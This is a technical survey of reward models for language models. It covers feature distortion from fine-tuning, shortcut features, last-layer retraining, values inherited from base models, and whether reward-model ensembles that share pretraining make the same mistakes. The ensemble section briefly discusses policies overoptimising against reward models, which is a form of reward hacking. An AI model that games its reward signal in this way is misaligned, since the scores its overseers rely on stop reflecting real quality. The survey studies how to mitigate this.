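Fine-tuning the whole model, starting with a random head, gained 2 points on familiar images and lost 7 on unfamiliar ones. This happens because the head is wrong at first, and the backbone changes to fit it while the head is still improving.

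Suppose, for example, that a backbone computes one feature, h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where x₁ is correctness in chat answers and x₂ is correctness in code. Both b₁ and b₂ start at 1, and the right score is 2(x₁ + x₂). The training data contain only chat, so x₂ is always 0 during training. The head multiplies h by a weight v, which starts at 0.5. If we train only the head, v rises to 2 and the score is right for both chat and code.

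If the backbone trains too, b₁ and v both move, but b₂ does not, because its gradient is multiplied by x₂. With a squared-error loss and very small steps, v² − b₁² stays constant, so training stops at v ≈ 1.29 and b₁ ≈ 1.55, whose product is 2. Chat answers get the right score, but a correct program that should score 2 scores only 1.29. If another feature, such as length, gives a wrong program a score of 1.5, the reward model ranks it above the correct one.

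Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. For two-layer linear networks with perfect pretrained features, they prove that fine-tuning from a random head leaves some error outside the span of the training data throughout training. Training the head alone brings that error to zero. Stopping early should therefore not fix the problem, and it didn't in their experiments. Even when they used the unfamiliar images to choose the stopping point, full fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for training the head alone.

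Their remedy is to train the head first, then the head and backbone together. In the example, v is already 2 when the backbone starts to train, so the error is zero and no weights change. On one dataset of animal photographs, this order moved the hidden states 17 to 19 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Three of the ten tests account for 87% of the average 7-point loss. Full fine-tuning did better than training the head alone on the two tests built to closely resemble the training data, and it can also do better on unfamiliar images when the pretrained features are poor. The measured distortion is milder than in the theory. On the animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the states of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, whereas in the linear theory some directions do not move at all.

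### The same comparison in reward models

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, looked for distortion in reward models built on Gemma 2B. They trained the models on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons, and tested them on new pairs from that collection and on two other datasets: HHH, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human judgements of chatbot answers.

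They also proposed a remedy, the generalizable reward model (GRM). It keeps the language model's original output matrix beside the new reward head, and both read the same hidden states. The training loss is

(1 − α) · preference loss + α · text loss,

where the text loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the chosen responses. With α at 0.01, the preference loss still dominates, but the hidden states have to remain useful for writing text.

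| Training pairs | Model | Unified-Feedback | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| | Trained backbone | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| | GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| | Trained backbone | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
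| | Trained backbone | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

Training the backbone on 8,000 pairs gained 3.9 points on familiar data but lost 3.7 on HHH, as the distortion theory predicts. With 40,000 pairs the loss disappeared, and Yang, Ding and colleagues conclude that enough data can offset the harm. The evidence for harm is thin, though, because the loss appears on HHH but not on MT-Bench, and HHH has only a little over 200 comparisons.

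With the backbone frozen, fifty times as many labels raised accuracy on Unified-Feedback by only 1.6 points, even though the model had a two-layer nonlinear head. With the backbone trained, the same increase raised accuracy by 6 points. The frozen model was therefore limited by its final hidden state rather than by a shortage of labels. Too little of what the annotators cared about was in a form that this head could learn to use, and training the backbone made more of it usable.

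In the main runs, "trained" means trained with low-rank adapters, which limit how far the hidden states can move. Changing every weight on so few pairs might therefore do more damage.

It is also unclear how much of GRM's advantage comes from protecting features. On Mistral 7B with 40,000 pairs, a GRM with a linear head raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 57.9% to 82.5%. Label smoothing, which only penalises overconfident predictions, raised it to 79.7%. GRM's lead was wider over the whole benchmark (78.3% against 72.1%), but some of its gain may come from less overfitting.

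GRM did hold up better than the ordinary reward model when used to search for high-reward responses. When reward models built on Mistral 7B picked the best of up to 405 responses, GRM's picks reached a gold score of about 1.5, compared with about 0.5 for the ordinary model's. But the text loss preserves what the base model learned whether or not it is desirable, and GRM models built on different base models still differ in their values.

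### Training adopts the feature that is easiest to extract

Distortion affects features that a backbone already represents well. A different problem arises when several features fit the training labels and the network learns to rely on one of them.

Researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It treated "the judge followed the lawyer" as a consequence of "the lawyer followed the judge" because the two sentences contain the same words. Of the training examples with this kind of overlap, 90% were true consequences and 10% were counterexamples. Probes on BERT's hidden states could identify who did what to whom more than 90% of the time. The fine-tuned model therefore relied on word overlap even though a feature that fit the training data better was available.

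Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, propose that two quantities predict the outcome: the share of training examples in which the misleading feature appears without the right one, and each feature's extractability, or how quickly a classifier learns to detect it. They measure extractability by training a classifier on a few examples, having it predict the next batch, adding that batch to the training set and repeating. The sum of the classifier's log losses, in bits, is the feature's description length, which is shorter for features the classifier learns early.

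They first tested this on sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of the number 2 as the misleading feature. When the right feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples. When the right feature was that the first number equals the last, which has a description length about a thousand times greater, the network failed to adopt it even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

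Results were similar in experiments with English grammar. Across 20 pairs of features, the easier the right feature was to extract relative to the misleading one, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlations ranged from −0.50 for GPT-2 to −0.82 for BERT.

A linear reward head shows where such a preference can come from. Suppose the chosen response is always more accurate than the rejected one, and usually longer. Ordinary pairs have the difference (s, 1) in hidden state, with length first and accuracy second, and counterexamples have (−s, 1). The number s says how strongly the backbone represents length compared with accuracy. If a share q of the pairs are counterexamples and the head's weights start at zero, the first full-batch training step moves them along the average difference,

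((1 − 2q)s, 1).

This ranks a counterexample correctly if 1 − (1 − 2q)s² is positive, which requires q to exceed (1 − 1/s²)/2.

| Strength of length relative to accuracy (s) | Counterexamples needed after one step |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | none |
| 1 | any share above zero |
| 2 | more than 37.5% |
| 4 | more than 46.9% |

Although accuracy is a perfect predictor in every row and length is not, the head still prefers the long wrong answer by a wide margin with 10% counterexamples and s = 4. More training reduces the number of counterexamples required. A single one was enough in the previous section's example, where the head trained until its direction settled. Real training runs stop long before that, often after one pass through the data.

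Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, generalise this to linear heads. Gradient descent tends towards the shortest weight vector that fits the training data, which favours features that vary a lot because they need only small weights. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction. If we whiten the pair differences in the example, the first gradient step puts all the weight on accuracy as long as there are any counterexamples.

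In their simulation, a misleading feature has five times the scale of the right one and agrees with the label 90% of the time. By their theorem, whitened training then puts a weight of about 0.97 on the right feature and 0.004 on the misleading one. Whitening also improved robustness on standard classifier benchmarks. Whitening can fail when the number of examples is close to the number of coordinates, because it inflates directions that contain mostly noise. Holstege and colleagues use a corrected estimate of the variances to limit this.

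### More pretraining changes which feature wins

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, asked where a preference for the better feature comes from. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They then fine-tuned these models and the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words, on tasks where a grammatical feature and a superficial one predicted the label equally well. For instance, the main verb might end in "-ing" in exactly those sentences that contain "the".

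Most of the models could learn most of the grammatical features when nothing else predicted the label. But when a superficial feature also predicted it, only the model pretrained on 30 billion words used the grammatical feature with any regularity, and even that model often did not. Adding counterexamples to the fine-tuning data shifted models toward the grammatical feature, and models with more pretraining needed fewer of them. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched when counterexamples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the data, and those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words switched at between 0.3% and 1%. Models pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched.

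For a reward model, this means that the base model both supplies features and influences which of them preference training will pick up. Although reward models often favour long answers, RoBERTa unexpectedly showed little preference for sentence length and usually chose grammar over it, even without counterexamples. This result comes from single sentences and may not apply to whole responses, but it suggests that much of the length bias in reward models comes from the preference data.

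According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann and Lampinen found the same tendency in image networks in 2020. When two features were equally useful, the networks usually favoured the one that was more linearly readable before training. In some cases, a network even relied on a less accurate feature because its relation to the label was linear. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding from training on labelled examples to training with a reward.

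Lovering and colleagues found that BERT and T5 could learn every one of the right features in isolation, so the models had the capacity. But if a feature is not extractable enough after pretraining, fine-tuning may still leave it unused because an easier one already explains the labels, a conclusion that bears directly on reward models. They add that their correlations do not establish cause. One could test this directly by making a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning and checking whether the model then adopts it sooner.

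### Retraining only the last layer

If a fully trained network relies on the wrong feature, its hidden states may lack the right one, or its head may give the right one too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguished these cases by training whole networks on data with a misleading feature, freezing the backbones, and fitting new heads on a small set in which that feature no longer predicted the label.

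The table gives accuracy on the worst-scoring group, such as water birds photographed on land, and average accuracy over all groups, before and after the head was replaced.

| Task | Misleading feature | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
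| Toxic comment or not | Mentions of social groups | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

A new linear head can only reweight what the hidden states contain, so the large gains mean that the better feature was already there. This is clearest in the bird data, where only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird against the "wrong" background. When the researchers trained a network without any such images, it classified only 38.4% of the worst group correctly. It got 94% on the same birds against plain grey, so it had learned good features for birds, but the background overrode them.

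A new head cannot always recover a feature. One set of experiments trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten digit above a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, a new head could not recover the vehicle with high accuracy, but it could when the digit was wrong in 1% of the training images. If the digit was always right, training put little pressure on the network to learn the vehicle, which was the harder feature.

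Another experiment measured how often networks classify an object by its shape instead of its texture when the two conflict. A standard network did so 21% of the time. Training only a new head on images without their usual textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81%, so in this case most of the gain required changing the backbone.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining the head brought no improvement when the held-out data had the same balance as the original training data. It traced earlier reports of gains in this setting mainly to better balance in the data used for the new head. Refitting a reward head on more of the same preference pairs therefore probably won't remove a bias toward warm or long answers.

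### An image generator as a reward backbone

*DiT-Reward* (by Yang and colleagues, a different team from GRM's) offers a comparison with far more training data. Its reward model uses the backbone of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 and reads hidden states from four of the backbone's layers. The benchmarks measure how often a model correctly predicts which of two images people preferred.

| Backbone | Training | ImageReward | PickScore | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
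|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 billion parameters | Head only | 57.5% | 60.9% | 78.0% | 72.3% |
| 8.1 billion parameters | Backbone and head | 67.0% | 66.7% | 85.6% | 77.6% |
| 2.5 billion parameters | Backbone and head | 57.9% | 60.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |

Training the backbone added 5.3 to 9.5 points. A frozen large backbone did about as well as a trained small one, so pretraining at a larger scale made up for the lack of adaptation. These results don't test for distortion, because the training mixture contains data from the sources of all four benchmarks. They correspond to the "familiar" column in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, where full fine-tuning also scores higher.

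DiT-Reward and HPSv3 share their preference data but not their backbone, so comparing the image-generation policies trained with them reveals more about inherited weaknesses. Both policies eventually produced stiff, frontal faces and invented details. But the HPSv3 policy drifted towards excessive contrast and saturation, with some implausible colours and shapes. The DiT-Reward policy kept the overall structure better but produced muted colours and stray faces, and followed the prompt less closely.

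Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to the backbones and their pretraining. The evidence for the artefacts is visual inspection of two training runs, so it is only suggestive. But we would expect such differences if preference training preserved many of the backbone's characteristics, even while updating its weights.

### Preferences learned in one language

Translation changes almost every token but should not change the quality of the answers, so it is a demanding test of what full fine-tuning preserves. When Razin and colleagues translated their chat pairs into French and Spanish, the fully trained explicit reward models kept roughly 60% of the advantage over guessing they had on the original pairs.

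Rewording the pairs without translating them already removed about a quarter of that advantage. Much of the loss therefore comes with any change of wording. The training pairs could not have taught a model French, so the preference must depend partly on features that the backbone shares across languages.

This comparison had no frozen backbone, so it doesn't show whether full training strengthened those shared features or distorted them. The theory of Kumar and colleagues suggests a risk that training on one language changes the features its text activates but not their counterparts in other languages. French and Spanish are also common in pretraining data. A language with little text on the web would be a harder test, because the backbone may not represent it with the same features even before fine-tuning.

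### When fine-tuning creates, reweights or damages a feature

Fine-tuning has the best chance of creating a feature when the labels depend on a new combination of things the backbone already encodes, such as whether a reply's tone matches the question's. It also needs many labels, including enough that no easier feature can explain. Trained backbones steadily outperform frozen ones on training sets of 8,000 to 400,000 pairs, which is consistent with fine-tuning creating features but does not prove it, because the same information could already have been present in earlier layers that the head cannot read.

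Fine-tuning on preference labels does not supply missing facts, however, because the labels carry too little information to teach general knowledge. After preference training, the CLIP-based scorers also still performed at chance when telling left from right, and fully trained reward models performed at chance on RM-Bench's code pairs.

Where the backbone already has a readable feature, preference training probably does little more than change how much the model relies on it. Probes found little difference between language models before and after preference training, and the bird classifiers needed only a new head. In such cases, the choice of preference pairs matters more than how many parameters the developer trains.

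Fine-tuning the whole backbone is most likely to do damage when the backbone is good, the head is randomly initialised, there are only a few thousand preference pairs, and the reward model will later score responses unlike its training data. Optimising a policy against the reward model produces such responses. A test on held-out pairs from the same collection would show the improvement but not the damage.

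## How much of a reward model's judgement comes from its base model?

Preference training leaves many of the base model's features in place. Researchers can measure how much those features affect the rewards by training reward models from different base models on the same preference pairs, with the same settings. Any consistent difference between the reward models must then come from the base models. The most detailed of these experiments use questions of value that have no right answer, such as whether love matters more than freedom. Others measure how often reward models are wrong on benchmarks.

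### Every possible one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) computed the reward that each of ten leading reward models assigns to every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Six of the models started from versions of Meta's Llama 3 and four from Google's Gemma 2.

Two of the reward models came from one developer, who trained both on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest reward, 4.56, to "LOVE". The Llama-based model gave its highest, 3.36, to "freedom" and gave "LOVE" 3.25. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means a 53% chance that an annotator would choose "freedom" over "LOVE". The Gemma-based model scored "freedom" at least 0.70 below "LOVE", which means a chance of at least 67% that the annotator would choose "LOVE". Both models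 rate "LOVE" highly and differ mainly over "freedom". The difference may be larger than usual because both are GRMs, whose training helps preserve what the base model learned.

Some oddities probably come from the preference data rather than the base model. Both models gave very low rewards to some words for minority groups, and Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in rejected responses. But many of the ten models gave common words higher rewards than rare ones, even after the researchers allowed for how positive each word is. The effect was significant in five models for "the greatest thing" and in eight for "the worst thing". Language models learn word frequencies in pretraining, so this effect may come from the base model.

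*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a 2026 follow-up by the same group, compared all pairs among the ten reward models to find what makes two of them rank tokens alike. Sharing a base model explained 27% of the variance. That figure is hard to interpret because the three models that ranked highest on RewardBench were all large and all used Gemma. When the regression also included closeness in RewardBench rank, the coefficient for sharing a base model was only 0.05, compared with 0.69 for closeness in rank. When it included developer and size too, the effect of sharing a base model did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. But a model's rank depends partly on its base model, so controlling for rank may remove some of the base model's effect.

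### Agency and communion

The follow-up used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "ability", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). The researchers wrote 27 versions each of the "greatest thing" and "worst thing" questions, then ranked the listed words by the rewards the same ten models gave them as answers. They scored only listed words on these 54 prompts because each word needs a separate run of the network.

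When the prompt was to name the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed when the prompt was to name the worst thing, as they should if the rankings reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly.

The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves, a random member of the higher group scores higher than a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a great deal. The difference is also relative, since both kinds of model had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3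 agency words.

A second word list covers five moral concerns. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models gave the higher ranks under both prompts. That looks more like a general tendency to score certain words highly than a difference in values.

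### The difference exists before preference training

The base models assign a probability to every answer, so the researchers checked whether those probabilities show the same pattern. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 82 agency and communion nouns. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher, and the order again reversed when the researchers asked for the worst thing. The versions with only pretraining showed the same pattern.

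The researchers also expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. They used the implicit reward from DPO, but with two separate models, π₁ and π₂, instead of one model before and after training:

r(x, y) = β ln [ π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x) ] + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. This is the reward that would turn π₁ into π₂ in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

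The raw ratio gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would produce. Suppose π₁ gives a junk token a probability of 10⁻¹² and π₂ gives it 10⁻⁹. The log ratio is 6.9. A real word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 gets only 1.6. The researchers therefore weighted the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, p and q:

score = ½(p + q)(ln q − ln p).

The junk token now scores about 0.000000003 and the real word scores 0.48. To test this score, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words had the highest scores.

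They then computed the score for turning Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B for each of the 85,517 tokens the two vocabularies share. "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50, and "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

The gap generally grew with model size, but this doesn't necessarily mean that larger models' values differ more, because the score also rises when each model becomes more confident in the same favourite word.

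The match between probabilities and rewards doesn't explain how a preference in the probabilities ends up in the rewards. A language model computes the probability of "love" from the hidden state before the word, while a reward head computes the reward from the hidden state after it. The researchers leave the mechanism to future work.

### How much preference data closes the gap

The ten public reward models differ in more than their base models, so the researchers trained their own from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using low-rank adapters, the Bradley-Terry loss and identical settings. They trained each model on either about 77,000 preference pairs collected by Skywork or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and scored the full vocabulary.

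On the Skywork data, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models was widest at the first snapshot. It narrowed over the first four snapshots but persisted for the rest of the 9,578 steps. By step 4,000, roughly nine in ten pairs of tokens were already in their final order. The two models had moved towards each other, with the Gemma-based one raising agency words such as "choice" and lowering communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "decision" and "accuracy".

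It took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma, and the source of the pairs mattered little. Runs with more pairs also had more training steps (about 13,000 in the largest and 1,600 in the smallest), so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of pairs. However, the gap on the Skywork data stopped narrowing well before training ended, so training longer on the same pairs would probably not have closed it.

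A reward model that started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap did not narrow during training on the Skywork data, and it still differed from the Llama-based model after 106,000 pairs. Public GRMs built on Gemma and Llama also differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. GRM's text loss may be the reason. Training GRMs and ordinary reward models on the same pairs from the same base models could test this.

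The whole pattern is plausibly a result of how preferences carry over to new responses. Few annotators compare "love" with "freedom", so the rewards for these words depend largely on where each base model places them in its representation space. As the training pairs become more numerous and varied, the rewards depend less on this placement.

### How far the value results extend

The controlled runs cover two dimensions of value and base models of 2 or 3 billion parameters, and the published training curves use a single prompt. Each setting has one run, so the reward head's random initialization may explain part of any particular gap, though it is less likely to explain the agreement across ten public reward models. All the base models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication on newer ones.

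One-word answers may also reveal little about how a reward model judges longer ones. Christian and colleagues used the ten reward models to score more than 7,000 things, people and concepts, many with names of several words, as candidates for the greatest ever. "Unconditional love" came first in five of the models, at least three of them Llama-based. Another Llama-based model put "Sports bra" first, and another put "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first. The researchers also searched for longer high-scoring strings, but their two- and three-token examples all come from one Gemma-based model, so they can't show whether the difference between families persists in longer answers.

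The wording of a prompt can change the results too. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested reward models on pairs of short descriptions, one of a morally acceptable action and one of an unacceptable action. A 70-billion-parameter model chose the acceptable action 39.4% of the time with the standard prompt and 99.6% of the time with a prompt that explained the task. The 54 prompts about the greatest and worst things are more robust than a single prompt, but they are all close variations on the same two questions.

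A tilt in values is different from a feature that the reward head can't use. Training moved "choice" and "families" up the rankings, so both backbones must represent these words well enough for a reward head to use them. The closest kind of blind spot is a feature with the wrong weight, although in this case there is no agreed right weight.

### Base models also affect the policy's values

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in policies. The study included eight training runs, one for each combination of instruction-tuned model (Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B), dataset (UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF) and method (DPO or reinforcement learning).

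The test describes, for example, a cake that the speaker thinks deserves one star out of five, and the model chooses what the speaker would tell the baker. The researchers then fit a formula from psychology to the choices:

U = w_inf·U_inf + w_soc·U_soc + w_pre·U_pre.

U_inf measures how well a listener could work out the true rating from the remark, U_soc measures how good the remark makes the listener feel, and U_pre measures how well it conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. A remark's probability is assumed to be proportional to e^(αU), where α sets how consistently the speaker picks the remark with the highest U.

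The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback raised the weight on information more than HH-RLHF did, but neither dataset made the two base models converge. Qwen ended with a higher weight on information and Llama with a higher weight on self-presentation. All eight runs began with supervised training on the chosen responses, which may have reduced the differences between base models.

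One measure, the balance that the speaker wants to project, did converge to nearly the same value in all four reinforcement learning runs, but the two base models still differed on it under DPO. The reinforcement learning runs all used ArmoRM as their reward model, so the shared reward may have overridden this particular difference.

Murthy and colleagues also found that Qwen usually placed less weight on the listener's feelings than Llama did. But in the one-word tests, the Qwen-based reward model favoured communion more than the Llama-based one. The two studies measure different things in models of different sizes, but the contrast is a reason not to treat "communal" or "individualistic" as a general trait of a model family.

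### Accuracy with the same preference data

To test how the base model affects accuracy, Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They used the same small dataset for all of them and chose the learning rate separately for each. They compared RewardBench scores among models of similar size. The best base model beat the default choice, Llama 3, by 3% to 14% in relative terms, and models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families did so consistently.

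A base model's general ability predicted much of the accuracy of the reward model built on it. Scores on several standard language-model benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more with that accuracy. But even the best single benchmark was a poor guide to which base models would produce the most accurate reward models.

Ahrabian and colleagues also tested how a base model's training affects the reward model. The Tülu 3 project released versions of Llama 3.1 8B from successive stages of training, and they built a reward model from each. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, whose Chat Hard category contains difficult comparisons of chat answers.

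| Starting point | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 93.9% | 53.7% | 64.7% | 79.1% | 72.9% |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 95.3% | 70.8% | 84.9% | 85.8% | 84.2% |
| + DPO | 94.7% | 69.1% | 82.3% | 80.1% | 81.6% |
| + reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 93.3% | 65.6% | 83.5% | 78.5% | 80.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, raised the overall score by 11.3 points, a relative gain of 15.5%. DPO then lowered the score by 3%, and reinforcement learning brought the total drop to 5%. These drops were measured in a single sequence of models, and the researchers call for further study.

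The gain from supervised fine-tuning seems to conflict with the probing results, in which pretrained and preference-trained models usually differed by less than 3 points. The type of comparison may explain this, since supervised fine-tuning also added only 1.4 points on ordinary chat pairs. Nearly all of the gain came from safety, reasoning and the harder chat pairs, where a small preference dataset may not be enough to make use of what the model learned in pretraining.

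### Does the base model still matter with millions of pairs?

Ahrabian and colleagues note that larger preference datasets might change their results. Liu and colleagues trained Skywork's second generation of reward models on 26 million pairs. *One Bias After Another* points out that these models share a training pipeline but have different base models, so they provide a test at a much larger scale.

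In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested two of them, both with 8 billion parameters. In most categories, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

| Category | Llama 3.1 base | Qwen3 base |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6% | 79.9% |
| Precise instructions | 66.3% | 50.0% |
| Math | 77.6% | 77.0% |
| Safety | 96.7% | 94.0% |
| Staying on topic | 98.4% | 96.4% |
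| Several right answers | 81.2 | 72.9 |
| Average | 84.1 | 78.4 |

The two reward models are almost equal on math but 16 points apart on precise instructions. That category has only 160 prompts, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap this large. One of its example instructions is to answer without the letter "u", which a model can check only if it encodes how its tokens are spelled. Differences in how well the two models encode spelling could therefore explain part of the gap, though nobody has tested this.

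Llama did better here, while Qwen2.5 did better in the experiments with little preference data, so no family is the best starting point in general. The model versions and benchmarks also differ, so the reversal doesn't show that more data changes which base model is best. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models and found that even different post-trained versions from the same lineage gave them different strengths. They also advise developers who use reinforcement learning to take the reward model and the policy from the same lineage, because performance can otherwise drop significantly.

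Benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to the values a reward model inherits from its base model. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 24 models, mostly reward models, and found that RewardBench scores correlated at 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes but at −0.37 with avoiding gender stereotypes. They did not hold the preference data fixed, so their results don't show how much of either tendency came from the base models.

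## Do reward models with the same pretraining make the same mistakes?

If the base model shapes how a reward model scores responses, reward models built on the same base model may share errors. Developers often average the scores of several reward models (an ensemble) to protect a policy from the errors of any one. When only one of five members overrates a response, the other four keep the average fairly low, but averaging does not help if all five overrate it.

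### Ensembles built on one pretrained model

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used an ensemble of reward models to decide which pairs of summaries people should label, on the idea that labels would be more informative for pairs the models disagreed about. They made several copies of one pretrained language model, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned all the weights. Each copy trained on its own random half of the pairs. Choosing 4,096 pairs by disagreement produced reward models that were no more accurate than choosing pairs at random did.

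To find out why, they treated a reward model trained on all the human labels as the truth and compared the ensemble's error on each pair with how much its members disagreed. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. At 0.36, disagreement explains about 13% of the variance in error.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the reward models in their ensembles were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. They did not test this, since no ensemble combined models with different pretraining. They also studied only summarisation.

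In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) also started every ensemble member from one pretrained model but got much better results. They trained five reward models on the same preference pairs, varying only the head's random starting weights and the order of the data. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model supplied the labels and served as the ground truth. Coste and colleagues combined the five rewards in three ways: the mean, the lowest, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

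In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, true quality never fell under the second and third rules. It fell under the mean when the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. All three rules still ended with higher true quality than the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules needed a small KL penalty to prevent a fall. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

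When a policy was trained on the mean of the five rewards with clean labels, the variance among those rewards almost tripled. The policy was apparently producing responses that only some members overrated, which an ensemble can catch even if its members share the same pretraining. Errors common to all five were evidently too small to reverse the gains in this setting. However, the labels came from another neural network, whose preferences may be easier for a reward model to learn than people's.

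The survey in *RewardUQ* (2026) shows that many projects save computation by training only several heads or adapters on one shared backbone. Linear heads on a frozen backbone can differ little in useful ways, because the Bradley-Terry loss is then convex and has no separate local minima for different heads to settle in. Long training pulls all the heads towards the same weights, except in directions that the training pairs don't affect, and no head can supply information that the hidden states lack.

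Reward heads trained on the same frozen model can still give the same response very different rewards. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten heads on the same data and a frozen Gemma 2B. On RewardBench responses, the variance of their rewards averaged more than 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2. Some of that spread may come from constant offsets between heads, which don't affect rankings.

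*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three linear heads on one backbone reduced overoptimisation compared with a single reward model. But the reward model and the larger model used as ground truth were both from the OPT family. If both had inherited an error from OPT's pretraining, the test would have counted that error as correct.

### Five pretrainings that differ only in their seed

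Eisenstein and colleagues ran the comparison that Gleave and Irving lacked. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes. The five runs at each size used the same architecture and collection of web text, and differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text that the model read.

They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. Two tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between chatbot replies. The third task was to judge whether an article supports its summary, and its training examples were labelled individually instead of in pairs.

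On held-out data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on summaries, 69.2% on chatbot replies and 91.3% on factual support, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 points. They differed much more when choosing the best of 16 new responses. The table shows how often two reward models chose the same response. Random choices would match 6% of the time.

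| Task | Parameters | Same pretraining | Different pretrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| | 770 million | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| | 3 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Chatbot replies | 220 million | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| | 770 million | 57.9% | 41.3% |
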